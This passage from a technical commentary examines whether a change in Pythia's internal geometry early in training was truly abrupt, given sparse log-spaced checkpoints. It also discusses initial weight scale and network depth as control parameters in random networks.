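Pythia's developers saved the model at step 0, at powers of two up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps. They released no checkpoints between steps 256 and 512, so nobody can tell from the checkpoints whether a change in that interval took one step or 256. Suppose the share of points in the working region was 2% at step 256 and 90% at step 512. A logistic curve through those two values takes about 185 steps to rise from 10% to 90%, and it fits them as well as a single-step jump does.

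The logarithmic axis adds to the impression of sharpness by giving the interval from step 256 to 512 the same width as that from 64,000 to 128,000. Logarithmic spacing is a sensible way to cover a run of 143,000 steps, but a whole learning curve can fall between two neighboring points. The data show that the model's internal geometry changed considerably within the first 0.4% of training, but not that the change was discontinuous.

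More closely spaced versions would not by themselves settle the question, because all 19 come from a model of one size. The Pythia family suits a further test because its models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained similarly. An experimenter could repeat only the first 1,000 steps at several sizes and save the model every few steps. If larger models had a shorter rise relative to the time before it, that would be evidence that the rise sharpens with size. It would still be a dynamical transition, because spending longer near a saddle point can have the same effect.

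The random networks in the same study have a proper control parameter, the size of their initial weights. Most paths moved toward a region where each document's tokens become nearly identical when the weights were small, and toward a region where the documents become hard to tell apart when they were large. For one standard initialization method, the switch occurred between weight standard deviations of 0.014 and 0.04.

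The number of layers could serve as the system size for this switch. The networks had between 28 and 48 layers, and movement per layer was roughly inversely proportional to depth. At that rate, doubling the number of layers would change a path's position by a factor of only about 1.5. Song and colleagues expect the overlap between the working and drifting regions to narrow in deeper networks. Testing this prediction, or testing whether the switch between the two drifting outcomes sharpens, would require a much wider range of depths and more values of the initial weight size near the switch.
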